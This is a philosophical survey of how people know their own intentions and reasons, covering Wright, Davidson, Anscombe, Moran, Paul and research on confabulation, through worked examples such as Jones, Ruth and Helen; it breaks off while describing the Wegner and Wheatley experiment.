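Wright could avoid the regress by limiting the account to intentions and letting judgements get their content in some other way. The University of Notre Dame notes allow that an objection about belief may not extend to all states of mind, but describe it as odd that belief alone should be independent of people's judgements. Wright would also have to explain the authority of "I believe that term ends on the 27th" differently from that of "I intend to resign", although both statements share the marks of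 avowals. This is a problem for his general account of self-knowledge, but not for an account of intention only.

Donald Davidson's theory of intending suggests another solution. Davidson thought that to intend to do something is to judge, without qualification, that doing it is desirable. *Davidson on Pure Intending* argues that this theory shares the main features of Wright's. But in Davidson's theory Jones judges that resigning is desirable, whereas in Wright's he makes a judgement about what he intends. If Davidson is right, Jones can form an intention without having any opinion about his own mind, and we would still need to explain how he knows he has formed it.

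Johnston makes a similar objection about concepts. He argues that judging a tomato to be red can't settle whether it is red unless the concept of red already applies to some things and not to others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a person can have the concept without knowing the colour of any particular object. It adds that Wright isn't trying to define redness in other terms, so he may use the concept when he describes people's judgements. This is a fair answer to the charge that his formula is a circular definition, but it doesn't help with the regress, because we still don't know what makes it true that a person has made a particular judgement.

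### The ideal interpreter

Wright developed a different version of his view in response to the regress. Davidson had proposed that the facts about a person's mind don't go beyond what an ideal interpreter with as much information as possible would conclude. Wright adds that making good sense of a person includes respecting what they say about themselves. The interpreter should disagree with them as little as possible and avoid attributing states of mind they don't acknowledge.

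The interpreter considers everything Jones says and does together. She may even decide that "I intend to resign" was a joke. So Jones's judgements don't have to determine his states of mind one at a time, and the regress doesn't begin. But Wright admits that this may only move the problem. Jones's states of mind now depend on the attitudes of a hypothetical interpreter, and we can ask what determines her attitudes.

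Miller had a different complaint about interpretation. Even when Wright relied on Jones's own judgements, he required them to fit the rest of Jones's view of himself and to make sense to other people in light of Jones's conduct. As Hossein Khani reports, Miller argued in 2007 that this wider fit, rather than the judgement, explains why we may believe Jones. If so, Wright's account fails the extremal test. It may also fail the independence test, because it brings in facts that bear on what Jones intends but don't depend on his judgement.

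Wright could point out that judgements about colour also need suitable light, which the observer doesn't create by judging. But one can describe the light without mentioning the tomato's colour. One can also say that Jones's letter stayed in a drawer without mentioning his intentions, but one can't judge whether his behaviour makes sense without considering what he might have intended. Miller's objection is therefore serious for anyone who thinks that Jones's judgement settles by itself what he intends.

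It is less serious for the claim that his judgement contributes. Suppose Jones and a colleague both clear their desks on Monday, in the same mood and with similar complaints about the office. Jones judges that he intends to resign, and his colleague judges that she intends only to tidy up. If nothing else distinguishes them, an interpreter who respects their judgements will attribute different intentions to them. Wright can say that their judgements help make the difference, while a defender of inner observation will say that each has detected a difference that was already there.

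Hossein Khani thinks that Wright may be able to meet part of Miller's objection, but that Wright gives interpreters too large a role. If other people's judgements determine what Jones intends, it is no longer clear how Jones knows his intentions directly. Hossein Khani would rather base the account on the person's own judgements and set self-deception aside.

Hossein Khani distinguishes two kinds of self-deception. If Jones were deceived about nearly everything in his own mind, he wouldn't be a rational person who could make judgements, and Wright's account begins by assuming that he can. If Jones is deceived only about resigning, the possibility of interpretation won't help. He can't correct himself by imagining what an interpreter would say, because he is the one who is deceived, and it would be absurd to require a real interpreter to check every intention he forms. Hossein Khani concludes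 that a general account of intention doesn't have to cover occasional self-deception, which he compares to a slip of the tongue.

The comparison between misspeaking and self-deception isn't quite right. If Jones says "retire" when he means "resign", his judgement about his intention is still correct, and he will withdraw the word as soon as someone repeats it to him. If he deceives himself about resigning, the judgement itself is wrong, and the account is about the connection between that judgement and his intention. Hossein Khani anticipates this objection and answers that we can distinguish the two cases only by assuming that we already know what Jones intends. But we often distinguish them by seeing what Jones takes back. Hossein Khani also says that intentions depend on judgements only in so far as people are not self-deceived, which looks like the condition Wright had to remove. He can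 say that it is now part of the background to the account and not one of its conditions, but Wright's presumption at least lets us recognize the exceptions.

### Whether the intention explains the judgement

It seems natural to say that Jones believes he intends to resign because he does intend to. Johnston argues that judgement-dependence can't allow for explanations like this. He assumes that an explanation stays true when we replace the explaining claim with one that is equivalent to it a priori. For Wright, "Jones intends to resign" is supposed to be equivalent, in the right conditions, to "Jones judges that he intends to resign". The replacement then gives us the claim that Jones believes he intends to resign because he is attentive and believes that he intends to resign, which explains nothing.

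According to the University of Notre Dame notes, this is convincing if we accept Johnston's assumption, but the assumption isn't true of explanations in general. For example, a triangle has equal angles because it has equal sides, and we know a priori that it has one if and only if it has the other. If we replace "equal sides" with "equal angles", we get the claim that the triangle has equal angles because it has equal angles, which is no explanation. So replacing part of an explanation with something equivalent a priori doesn't always leave us with an explanation.

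Johnston could exclude the triangle case by restricting his assumption to causal explanations, since the triangle's sides don't cause its angles. But then he would have to show that Jones's intention causes Jones to believe that he has it. This is true on an investigative model, but Wright denies it, so Johnston's argument can't settle the dispute unless he has another reason to think the connection is causal. The ordinary remark that Jones believes it because it is true is too vague to be such a reason.

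Richard Holton draws a distinction that may be more troublesome for Wright. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Holton thinks that concepts, rather than properties, depend on human responses. Philip Pettit similarly suggests that our concept of red picks out whichever property makes things look red to normal people in normal conditions. That property might turn out to be a feature of surfaces that would exist even if no one saw it.

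If the concept of intention works in this way, it may pick out whatever state normally goes with people's judgements that they intend something. That state could be a stored plan in the brain, which a monitor detects. We might then know a priori that people are normally right about their intentions, even though their judgements track a state that is independent of those judgements. An investigative model would then be able to explain much of what Wright thought only his own account could.

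The two accounts still disagree about one sort of case. Suppose Jones attentively judges that he intends to resign on Friday, and everything he says and does fits this, but he dies before then, and the plan that usually accompanies such judgements was never in his brain. If "intention" refers to the plan, Jones was wrong. For Wright, there was no further fact about his intention that he could have got wrong. Nobody would ordinarily think of checking Jones's brain, which seems to favour Wright, but this doesn't show that intentions have no hidden nature. People don't check the chemistry of water before drinking it either, and water does have a hidden nature.

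### Judgements about a past intention

Dorit Bar-On objected that people make statements about states of mind they had at other times, and that these don't have all the marks of avowals. An account that simply gives weight to the opinions people form about themselves in good conditions can't explain the difference. Wright thinks the account could include this difference, but only after saying which opinions are avowable without assuming that people have a special way of knowing them. He admits that he hasn't yet done this.

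We can see what the account implies for past intentions by adding times to Wright's conditional:

C at t → (S intends at t to φ ↔ S judges at t that she intends to φ)

On this view, Jones's judgement on Monday helps to determine what he intended on Monday. When he recalls that intention a month later, he is tracking a fact about the past. If he misremembers and says that he was only daydreaming about leaving, his mistake doesn't change what he intended. This fits Wright's reply to Kripke, in which Jones knew at the time what he meant by "+" and later remembers it.

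One could instead let the present judgement count, so that Anna intended to propose Maria if and only if she now judges, in good conditions, that she did. But good conditions would have to include something about her memory. Requiring that she remembers correctly would amount to requiring whatever it takes for her to be right. Requiring that she has retained her earlier intention would assume that she already had one, just as walking round a pear to judge its shape assumes that it already has a shape. Wright can't simply presume that her memory is good, as he presumes that people aren't deceiving themselves, because he accepts that someone with a very bad memory can lose all credibility about what she recalls. So a present judgement about a past intention fails at least one of his tests, and seems, if anything, to track the intention rather than help determine it.

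On the version with an ideal interpreter, both judgements might count. The interpreter should respect what Anna thought at the time and may also have to respect what she says now, while making the best sense of everything else she does. But then her conflicting answers on Monday and Friday are as awkward as before. The interpreter would do better to treat the later answer as a memory, and so as evidence that may be good or bad.

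Anna's own case is harder for Wright than Jones's, because she may have made no relevant judgement before the telephone rang. She was attending to the meeting rather than to what she intended, so conditions C didn't hold and the conditional doesn't apply. Asking what she would have judged if she had considered the question doesn't help, because considering it might have changed what she intended, just as turning on the light might change the chameleon's colour. If Anna was nevertheless going to propose Maria, her judgement didn't make that true.

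## Knowing an intention by deciding, acting or expressing it

Anna may have made no judgement about her intentions before the telephone rang, but she was in the middle of doing something. If a colleague had asked what she was doing, she could have said, without observing herself, that she was proposing Maria. Several philosophers think first-person authority begins with the fact that a person speaks about her intentions as the one who forms them, acts on them or expresses them, and not as their best-placed observer. This is plausible for what she intends now, but it is less clear how it applies to a plan that she made yesterday and has since dropped.

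### The shopper and the detective

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) compares knowing what one is doing to knowing the position of one's limbs. People can usually say whether a knee is bent without looking, and they don't rely on a tingle that accompanies bent knees. She calls this knowledge "without observation". It counts as knowledge because people can get it wrong, as someone might after an anaesthetic.

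Anscombe thinks people know their intentional actions without observation too. On her account, an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the person "Why are you doing that?" and expect a reason rather than a cause. The question doesn't apply if the person was unaware of doing it. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, gives the example of a cook who chops vegetables on a board without realizing it still has soap on it. He is intentionally making a salad but not intentionally putting soap in it.

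In one of Anscombe's best-known examples, a man goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. Suppose the two lists are identical and both say "butter", but the basket contains margarine. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the detective should correct his list, because it was supposed to record what was in the basket. The shopper should put the margarine back. It would be absurd for him to cross out "butter", since his mistake was in what he took.

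If a man says to himself "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B, Anscombe says his mistake is in what he did, like that of a shopper who buys something that isn't on his list. Her readers disagree about whether the man knew what he was doing. Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'*, thinks he knew he was pressing Button A and only his performance needs correcting. Eylem Ozaltun argues that the knowledge Anscombe has in mind is knowledge of what actually happens, so he can't have known that he was pressing a button he didn't press. Ozaltun's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "know". The dispute matters less for knowledge of intentions, because on either reading the man meant to press Button A and can say so.

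In *Anscombe on 'Practical Knowledge'*, the philosopher Richard Moran (2004) observes that Anscombe's shopping list example fits knowledge of what one is going to do better than knowledge of what one is doing now. He also thinks that knowing the position of one's limbs is a poor model for practical knowledge, the knowledge people have of their own intentional actions. Anscombe says that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", but being aware that one's knee is bent does nothing to bend it.

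She also denies that an intention is an extra item that turns a mere movement into an intentional action. In another example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house, knowing that it will kill the people inside. If his intention were a separate item in his mind, it seems he could make it true that he only meant to earn his wages just by telling himself so. Millgram finds this argument unconvincing as it stands. On the rival view, an intention is a state that directs the action, so it already has to fit what the man is doing, and he can't replace it with a more comfortable one. Nichols and Stich could accept that view and add that their monitor detects the state.

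Anscombe grants that someone can form a complete intention that never shows in what she does, because something prevents her or she changes her mind. Anscombe wants to start from what people do, but such cases can lead philosophers to look for intentions only in the mind. Her comparison with a shopping list helps least here, because there is no action to compare with the intention.

### Settling what to do

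Moran's outward-looking method applies most simply to belief. Someone who wants to know whether she believes it will rain normally thinks about the weather, not about herself. Moran suggests that she can likewise answer "What do I intend to do?" by deciding what to do. In deciding, she forms an intention, so she doesn't need to look inward to check that she has it.

Moran doesn't claim that people always learn their attitudes this way. A woman in therapy may become convinced, from her dreams and behaviour, that she feels betrayed by a parent who died, but still answer no when she asks herself whether her parent betrayed her. Moran argues that even if she had a perfectly reliable inner detector, she would know that she had the attitude but be unable to endorse it.

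He finds a similar problem about intention in Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. Back at the tables, the gambler may look to his resolution for reassurance that he won't play, just as a friend might treat it as evidence. But the resolution lasts only as long as he stands by it. If he has to treat it as evidence of what he will do, he has already begun to waver.

These examples show that detecting an intention isn't the same as being committed to it, but some mechanism may still detect it. A monitor could register the gambler's decision each time he renewed it, and the commitment would still be his.

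The philosopher Sarah Paul accepts much of this but thinks the method works less well for intention than Moran supposes. If the outward question is what it would be best to do, the answer often won't reveal what a person intends. A drinker may know that he is going out to get drunk tonight, although every reason he can think of is against it. A shopper facing twenty identical tins of soup has no reason to prefer any of them, but takes one anyway. Belief is different because its only standard is truth. Someone who concludes that it is raining has no further question about whether to believe it, but someone who concludes that she ought to stop smoking can still coherently intend to carry on.

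Paul proposes that people know what they intend by deciding. A runner who reaches a fork in an unfamiliar trail may choose the right-hand path without weighing any reasons, and she then knows which way she will turn. By deciding, she commits herself to planning around that choice and acting on it. Moran could say that his question was always "What shall I do?", and he does describe practical deliberation as ending in a decision. This brings him close to Paul, although she allows for decisions that no deliberation supports.

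Paul holds that a decision is a conscious thought, such as "It's settled, I'll go right", and that a person makes a decision by taking the thought as one. Carruthers would reply that the runner is aware only of a silent sentence and has to infer from it that she has decided. This disagreement is fundamental because Paul's account requires conscious decisions. If Carruthers is right, the runner does not know her intention by making it, though the sentence may still be a good sign of what she intends.

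Paul thinks a parallel account of belief would fail. A man may sincerely judge that women are as musically talented as men and still consistently hire men for his orchestra. We would then conclude that he never really believed what he judged. But if he decides to clear out the garage and doesn't, we usually say that he changed his mind or is putting it off. He could reasonably do either without anything about the garage changing, because there are many worthwhile ways to spend a Saturday. So a person who decides to do something normally comes to intend it, even if he never acts.

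She allows for exceptions. A woman may decide to end a love affair when her passion for the man is so strong that she could never try to leave him, and then it is doubtful that she intended to leave. But to show that she lacked the intention, we need to know her situation when she decided. Her later conduct isn't enough, because a change of mind would explain it just as well. This is a sensible view of ordinary plans, but it gives other people few ways to challenge what someone says she once intended.

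### Answering for an intention

Moran says that a person takes responsibility for her attitudes when she makes up her mind. Bilgrami (2010), in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, connects responsibility with self-knowledge more directly. He begins with P. F. Strawson's view that human freedom is bound up with practices such as blame and reactions such as resentment. When we resent what someone did, we presuppose that she acted freely. Bilgrami adds that we also presuppose that she knew the states of mind she acted from. If a guest makes a cruel joke out of envy but doesn't know she is envious, Bilgrami thinks we aren't justified in resenting her for the envy.

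He admits this is controversial. We often resent people for contempt or selfishness they haven't noticed in themselves, and we sometimes think they should have noticed. Even if he is right, the argument establishes when blame is fair but doesn't explain how the person came to know her state of mind.

Bilgrami has a separate argument about commitments, such as Jones's supposed commitment to resigning. A person who fails to live up to a commitment must try to do better, and she can't try to live up to something she doesn't know about. He writes about beliefs and desires, but intentions seem to be good examples of commitments too. Someone who intends to write to her aunt but keeps forgetting reproaches herself and tries again. The argument applies only while she has the commitment, because once she gives up the idea of writing, she has nothing to live up to and doesn't need to know that she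 ever intended it.

Philip Pettit also thinks that people know their minds by making them up, and he explains why others can rely on the result. Suppose a man tells his sister that, as far as he can tell, he is going to help her move house. If he doesn't turn up, he can say that he misread his own mind or that he changed it. If he instead avows the intention outright, he gives up the first excuse, and if he promises, he gives up both. He can do this because he can make up his mind and stick to it, and his sister can trust him because he will look bad if he doesn't. But if he tells her a year later that he had intended to help, he can't make this true by sticking to anything. He may have misremembered, and nobody would think badly of him for saying so.

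### Giving voice to an intention

On Pettit's account, a speaker vouches for his intention. Expressivists compare avowals to something simpler, such as a groan or a smile. On the simplest version of this view, saying "I'm going to have a biscuit" expresses an intention, as reaching for the tin would, and doesn't report anything the speaker has found out. That would explain why we don't ask her how she can tell, just as we wouldn't ask someone who groans.

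Wright objects that avowals, unlike groans, have connections with other statements. If Ruth says on Monday "I'm going to paint the kitchen" and on Friday "On Monday I was going to paint the kitchen", the second statement is true if the first was. This is hard to explain if she stated nothing on Monday. He adds that people also avow things silently. Ruth may think that she is going to paint the kitchen with the same authority as if she had said so, though she has shown nothing to anyone. A secret agent under torture may hide every sign of pain. He knows that he is in pain and that he intends to give nothing away, and he can carry out that intention only by not showing it.

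Dorit Bar-On answers the objection about tense by distinguishing what a speaker does from the sentence she uses to do it. The sentence "I'm going to paint the kitchen" is a true or false statement about Ruth, and it can appear in the past tense or after "if". But when Ruth says it, she expresses the intention itself, not a belief about it. Bar-On adds that people can express their states of mind in thought as well as aloud, so an avowal doesn't need an audience.

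David Finkelstein also holds that an avowal can both express a state of mind and be true or false. On his view, a state of mind is conscious if the person is able to express it simply by ascribing it to himself. The agent's pain is conscious on this view because he could express it by saying "I'm in pain", even though he is using all his strength not to.

These replies show that expressivism doesn't turn statements into noises. The appeal to ability is less satisfying as an account of knowledge, because we may want to know what enables the agent to say the right thing. An expressivist can answer that pain enables him to say he is in pain, as it would enable him to scream. But an expressivist can't give that answer about an intention the agent no longer has, which fits Bar-On's own point against Wright about past states of mind. When Ruth says on Friday what she was going to do on Monday,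 she can at most express what she now remembers.

### The green kitchen

Suppose that on Monday Ruth decided to paint the kitchen green at the weekend. On Wednesday she saw a friend's green kitchen, disliked it and dropped the plan. She hadn't bought any paint or told anyone. On Friday her brother asks whether she ever thought of doing anything about the kitchen, and she says at once that at the start of the week she was going to paint it green.

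Ruth can't have found this out by the outward-looking method, because if she considers what to do about the kitchen, she will conclude that she should leave it white. Paul agrees that deciding afresh doesn't tell people what they intended before. Paul thinks this matters little, because what people will do depends on their present intentions, not their past ones. But people care about past intentions for other reasons. Ruth's brother may want to know whether she was about to paint over the wall their father had decorated, and he may resent it if she was.

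On Monday, Ruth's statement "I'm going to paint the kitchen green" was like the shopper's list in Anscombe's example. If she had picked up a tin of blue paint by accident, she would have needed to change the tin. On Friday, her statement is like the detective's list. If she had in fact decided on blue, then "green" is a mistake in what she says, and she can't correct it by what she paints. Teichman sets past-tense questions aside in his account of Anscombe because they involve memory, which changes the sense in which a person can simply say the answer.

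In many ordinary cases, a person may know what she intended yesterday because she is still committed to it, but that commitment doesn't show when or how she adopted the plan. If Ruth still meant to paint the kitchen on Friday, she could avow that intention and add that she had had it since Monday. But her avowal wouldn't support "since Monday", because she might have dropped the plan on Wednesday and taken it up again on Thursday. Paul describes someone who finds that he still intends to build a house for squirrels but can't think why. He may carry on if he remembers deciding to build it, but otherwise the intention will begin to seem alien to him, and he may reasonably think the matter over again.

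In the actual case, Ruth has no commitment left. A defender of this answer could rightly point out that she gave up the plan deliberately and knew what she was giving up, which distinguishes her from someone who only considered green and rejected it. But by Friday she has to remember what she gave up on Wednesday, which is the same problem over a period two days shorter.

Perhaps, then, she relies on evidence. Moran says something similar about belief, that a person may relate to her past beliefs almost as an outside interpreter would. If Ruth finds a receipt for green paint in ten years and doesn't remember buying it, she will have to work out what she was planning, and her brother could do so equally well. On Friday, though, there is no receipt, and he could only guess. A self-interpretation theorist will say that she has better evidence, such as a memory of picturing green walls and of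 the words "I'll do it on Saturday". But she might remember the same things if she had been daydreaming. If she is sure that she had decided, either she is more confident than this evidence justifies, or she remembers more than these images and words.

The best answer is that she remembers more. Paul's account extends to memory in two ways. Ruth may remember making the decision, or she may have forgotten the occasion and kept only the knowledge it gave her, as people remember that Paris is the capital of France without remembering how they learned it. In the second case, she needs no new grounds on Friday, because she knew on Monday what she intended and hasn't lost that knowledge. This explains how she can answer at once and how she can be wrong. She may have forgotten, or she may misremember an idea as a decision. She may also be tempted to make the opposite mistake and, now that she dislikes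 green kitchens, tell her brother that she was only toying with the idea. Nobody could correct her, because she left no trace of the plan.

The answer gives Ruth the authority of a witness. She knows what she intended better than her brother does, but she can no longer determine what it was. The answer also requires that she knew her intention at the time. Paul can explain that for Ruth, who consciously decided, but Anna may have started her sentence without deciding anything. Anscombe's account suits Anna better, because Anna could know without observation that she was proposing Maria in the course of doing it. Memory would then have to preserve that knowledge through a ten-minute telephone call. None of these views explains how it does so, and the answer may well be the kind of causal explanation that defenders of inner observation were looking for.

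## Whether authority over what one intended extends to why one acted

Ruth's brother might then ask why she had wanted a green kitchen. She may answer, as quickly and confidently as she told him about the plan, that it would have brightened a dark room. Even philosophers who agree that she can usually say what she intended are divided over this answer. Some think she knows her reason much as she knows her intention. Others think she is now explaining her own behaviour, and could get it wrong as easily as her brother could.

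### A reason and a cause

In the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students in 1933–34, Wittgenstein imagines showing someone a colour sample, calling it "red", and then asking him to paint a red patch. Asked why he chose that colour, the man points to the sample and says that his patch matches it. He has given a reason, and giving a reason means showing a way that leads to the action, as one might set out a calculation that leads to a result.

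The man can point to the sample whether he picked it up and copied it or painted the patch automatically and compared the two only when Wittgenstein asked. In the second case, his reason is a "justification post hoc".

Reasons eventually run out, and if Wittgenstein keeps asking why, the man may give a cause instead. He may say that he once heard the word "red" while looking at the sample, and that this colour has come to mind ever since. A claim about a cause is a hypothesis, well founded if many experiences show that actions like this regularly follow such conditions, but nobody needs those experiences to state a reason. Wittgenstein thinks the word "why" misleads us because we use it to ask for both reasons and causes. We then imagine that a motive is a cause "seen from the inside", which the agent knows directly and everyone else has to guess.

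This would explain why people speak about their reasons with authority, but authority over a post hoc justification is fairly easy to have. The man can hardly be wrong that the patch matches the sample, since he has both in front of him. If he says he chose the colour because it matched, he is making a claim about what he did earlier, and Wittgenstein needs to explain what makes that claim true.

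People can sometimes identify the reasons they acted on. Suppose a pupil who has to square 1, 2, 3 and 4 writes 1, 4, 9, 16. His answers fit the rule of squaring, but they also fit any number of other rules. If he wrote the rule out in algebra and worked from it, then he used that rule and not the others. Someone who reaches a decision on paper could likewise point to the reasons she used. But people often decide without going through any such steps.

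### Two reasons for hiring Daniel

Suppose Helen hires Daniel as an editor at her small publishing firm. He had the best references of any applicant and asked for the lowest salary. Helen knew both facts and thought both counted in his favour. She tells a colleague that she hired him because of his references.

The philosopher Donald Davidson raised a problem about this "because" in a 1963 article. Speaks (2004) explains in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that, for Davidson, a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards a kind of action and a belief that one's own action is of that kind. Helen wants a good editor and believes that hiring Daniel will get her one. She also wants to save money and believes that hiring him will do that. Either pair makes her choice reasonable, yet she may have acted on only one of them. Davidson argued that the pair she acted on is the one that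 caused her to hire Daniel. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he thought nothing else could distinguish it from the other pair.

Many philosophers then believed that reasons couldn't be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives the example "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude", which on their view doesn't cite his decision as a cause of his kneeling. Some argued that a reason is logically connected to the action it explains, whereas a cause and its effect must be distinct events. Davidson replied that such connections depend on how we describe the events. Even if we describe a patient's pain as the event that the dentist's drilling caused, the drilling and the pain are still two events.

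Davidson's opponents could say that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a pattern. But hiring Daniel fits both Helen's concern for good editing and her habit of saving money. The opponents might look for finer differences, such as whether she would feel cheated if the references were forged, and whether she would mind as much if Daniel asked for a rise. Davidson can treat these reactions as signs of which belief and desire led her to hire him.

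His challenge shows that having a reason isn't enough for acting on it. It is less clear that only a cause could distinguish a reason someone acts on from one they merely have. Helen may in any case have acted on both reasons.

Davidson recognized that causation isn't enough either. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and realizes he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. The philosopher Bill Brewer points out that the climber lets go because of this belief and desire in one sense, but they aren't the reason for which he does it. A causal theory therefore has to say that the reason caused the action in the right way, and Speaks asks whether that leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'.

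### What Helen can be right about

Helen's remark about the references could mean three things. She may mean that she had this reason, in that she believed the references were excellent and counted this in Daniel's favour. She may mean that she acted on this reason and hired him for his references. Or she may mean that without the references she would have chosen someone else.

Helen could have hired Daniel in light of his references even if the low salary would have led her to hire him anyway had they been ordinary. Or suppose that the prospect of saving so much money flustered her, and she clicked on Daniel's name by mistake. She wouldn't have sent him the offer if she hadn't wanted to save money, but she didn't send it in order to save money. Her choice may also have depended on something she never counted as a reason. The Brains Blog's *Confabulation* mentions abundant evidence that gender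 and ethnicity bias people who select candidates from their CVs. Helen might have rejected the same application from a woman, even though she thought only about references and salaries.

On the inner-observation view, Helen could detect her belief about the references and her wish for a good editor, so she has authority about whether she had this reason to hire Daniel. But Nichols and Stich think she needs a theory of mind to say what moved her. If her monitor copied "hire Daniel for his references" instead of just "hire Daniel", she might also know the reason in light of which she acted, provided her practical reasoning had labelled the decision correctly. She still wouldn't know from the copy what she would have done if the references had been worse, because the decision doesn't contain that information.

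On the self-interpretation view, Helen's only advantage is extra evidence, such as having said "what a reference!" to herself. This is useful evidence that she had the reason, but weaker evidence that she acted on it. An accountant who has compared Helen's last fifty appointments with the salaries the applicants wanted may know better than she does whom she would otherwise have chosen.

Wright's account concerns intentions, but we could extend it to the reasons that belong to them. If Helen attentively judges, while making the offer, that she is hiring Daniel for his references, her judgement would help to make it true that she is treating them as her reason. This is plausible if the reason is part of her plan, because it will then affect what she does next. For example, she might give Daniel a difficult manuscript straight away. But the extension can't cover what she would have done without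 the references. Understanding such a claim gives us no reason to trust people's judgement about it before we have evidence, so it would fail Wright's a priori test.

The Default View could include a rule that we accept people's stated reasons unless rejecting them makes better sense of what they do. This rule would also give Helen authority about the considerations in light of which she acted. But we don't accept her opinion of what she would have done by default, and would rather look at her other appointments.

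Moran and Paul can say that Helen knows her reason for hiring Daniel because she decides to hire him for that reason. Her answer is also the kind that Anscombe's question "Why?" is meant to elicit. On these views, her authority about her intention extends to the reason for which she acts, though not to everything that influenced her. Defenders of self-interpretation deny that she has this authority even about her reason.

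### Knowing a cause without evidence

Davidson's view that reasons are causes seems to conflict with giving Helen this authority, because if claims about causes are hypotheses, she should need evidence for what she says. Davidson didn't accept this. Speaks quotes him as granting that people are occasionally wrong about their reasons and may accept evidence that they are, but maintaining that "you usually have no evidence and make no observations". Davidson added that we can sometimes become convinced of a causal connection without direct inductive evidence. Speaks objects that this doesn't explain how people know their reasons.

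Still, Helen could know her reason immediately even if it is a cause. Wittgenstein's contrast rules this out only if people can know causes only by conjecture from repeated experience, which seems too strict. A man who jumps when a door slams knows at once what made him jump, without comparing this slam with earlier ones.

Helen's case is not quite like his, because she doesn't feel her belief about the references pushing her towards a decision. But she may know that she is hiring Daniel for his references because she decided to hire him on that ground. If Davidson is right, this is also a fact about causes, and she can know it without thinking of it in those terms, just as a cook can know that an egg has set without knowing anything about proteins.

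This removes an obstacle to saying that Helen knows her reason immediately, but it doesn't show that she does. Someone who thinks she does still has to explain why the consideration on which she takes herself to decide is normally the one that moves her. If the salary alone moved her, and the references were just something respectable to think about, it would still have seemed to her, wrongly, that she was deciding because of the references.

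### Making up a reason

If Helen then sincerely gave the references as her reason, she might be confabulating. In the best-known example of this, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers why they preferred one of several identical pairs of stockings, and the shoppers praised its knit or sheerness.

In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) argues that people who confabulate aren't necessarily wrong about their attitudes. The shoppers may well have preferred the stockings they chose, but their explanations were ill-grounded. Helen likewise wanted to hire Daniel and can say so with authority, whatever she gets wrong about the references. Bortolotti adds that ill-grounded explanations often lead to other ill-grounded beliefs. Helen might conclude that her firm always hires on merit.

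It is not obvious why people in this position don't just say "I don't know". Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, suggests that we have a rational obligation to explain our attitudes by the reasons for which we hold them, and to know that the explanation is true. In her example, someone prefers an expensive yogurt and says that the advertising made it look sophisticated. Even if this is correct, we think something is wrong with the preference and expect to hear about the flavour. Keeling thinks people want to have met the obligation, so when they have no reason to report, they give too much weight to any plausible reason and ignore contrary signs, such as not remembering having thought about it.

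Her proposal explains why people make up reasons even when they know nobody will read what they write, which fear of embarrassment does not explain. The proposal also predicts that people invent reasons more readily for themselves than for others. They seem to do so, though Keeling admits that nobody has tested this directly.

Keeling goes further and takes people's belief in the obligation as evidence that they have it. If they do, knowledge of one's own reasons would differ in kind from knowledge of other people's. This step is less convincing, because people could keep asking each other for reasons even if many of the answers were false, as long as they sounded sensible. She allows that people may be no more reliable about their own reasons than about anyone else's.

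### Being held to a reason

The philosopher Victoria McGeer emphasizes that people regulate their own conduct. Strijbos and de Bruin (2015), in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*, use her work to argue that someone who states her reasons is partly committing herself to act accordingly. They compare this with adults explaining a child's behaviour to her. A father who says "You gave her the ball because it was her turn" may be teaching his daughter to take turns as much as describing what went through her head. So when Helen says she hired Daniel for his references, we should judge her statement partly by what she does later. If she turns down a well-recommended applicant next month to save money, her colleagues can remind her of what she said.

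Strijbos and de Bruin think that deliberation alone often fails to make people act as they have committed themselves to acting. They describe a parent who keeps sincerely concluding that time with the children matters more than promotion, but keeps working late. Eventually his spouse stops listening to his conclusions and wants him to change his habits. Moran would regard techniques for managing oneself as treating one's own mind from the outside. Strijbos and de Bruin reply that a person can have good reasons for using them, as when someone rings a friend to cheer herself up. Helen could ask a colleague to hide the salary figures until she has read the references. Her explanation of the next appointment would then more likely be true.

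But none of this can correct what she said about Daniel. Suppose the salary decided Helen's choice, and Leila, an applicant whose references were almost as good, asks why she didn't get the job. Helen tells her that Daniel had better references, and for the next twenty years she hires on references alone. She has lived up to her answer, but it is still false. Jefferson describes confabulation as involving a lack of knowledge about one's own past, and Helen doesn't gain that knowledge from her later appointments. Keeling's account also supports the objection, because the obligation she describes requires a true explanation.

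The best reply is to accept this and claim less. Strijbos and de Bruin say only that the adequacy of a self-interpretation doesn't depend entirely on past states of mind, and that their view partly reduces the damage confabulation does to first-person authority. In a later paper, de Bruin and Strijbos also separate the question of whether people represent their own minds correctly from the question of why we give special weight to what they say. In her answer, Helen tells Leila how she came to hire Daniel, and Leila could challenge that account by producing an email in which Helen worried about the wage bill. Helen also tells Leila which consideration she is prepared to stand by, and she alone has authority over this because nobody else can make the commitment for her. But making that commitment isn't the same as knowing why she hired him. If she had committed herself to judging by references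 before she opened the applications, the commitment could have guided her choice, and she would have had a better claim to know why she made it.

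## Experiments on people's reports of their intentions and reasons

Helen's colleagues can't make her choose again with worse references for Daniel, so they can't check what she would have done. Psychologists can do something similar by putting different people in slightly different situations and comparing how their behavior differs with what they say influenced them. They can also record a choice and ask about it later, or secretly tamper with the record. Most of this research concerns the causes of what people do, and much less of it tests whether they remember what they intended.

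### Stopping on the swan

Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), imagine someone in a park who thinks a branch is about to move just before it does. If this kept happening, she would start to feel that she was moving the branch. They think people are in the same position with their own arms and legs. On their theory, a person feels that she has willed an action when she takes one of her thoughts to have caused it. She is most likely to do this if the thought came just before the action and matched it, and if nothing else seems to have caused the action.

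They tested the timing on 51 students. Each student shared a computer mouse with an accomplice posing as another student. They both put their fingertips on a small board attached to the mouse and moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about fifty small objects. Every half-minute or so they stopped, and the student marked on a line how far she had intended the stop, from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop". Through headphones she heard a word, such as "swan", and music that told her when to stop. She didn't know that on four occasions the accomplice had instructions to stop the cursor on the object she heard named. On those occasions, she heard the word thirty seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it.

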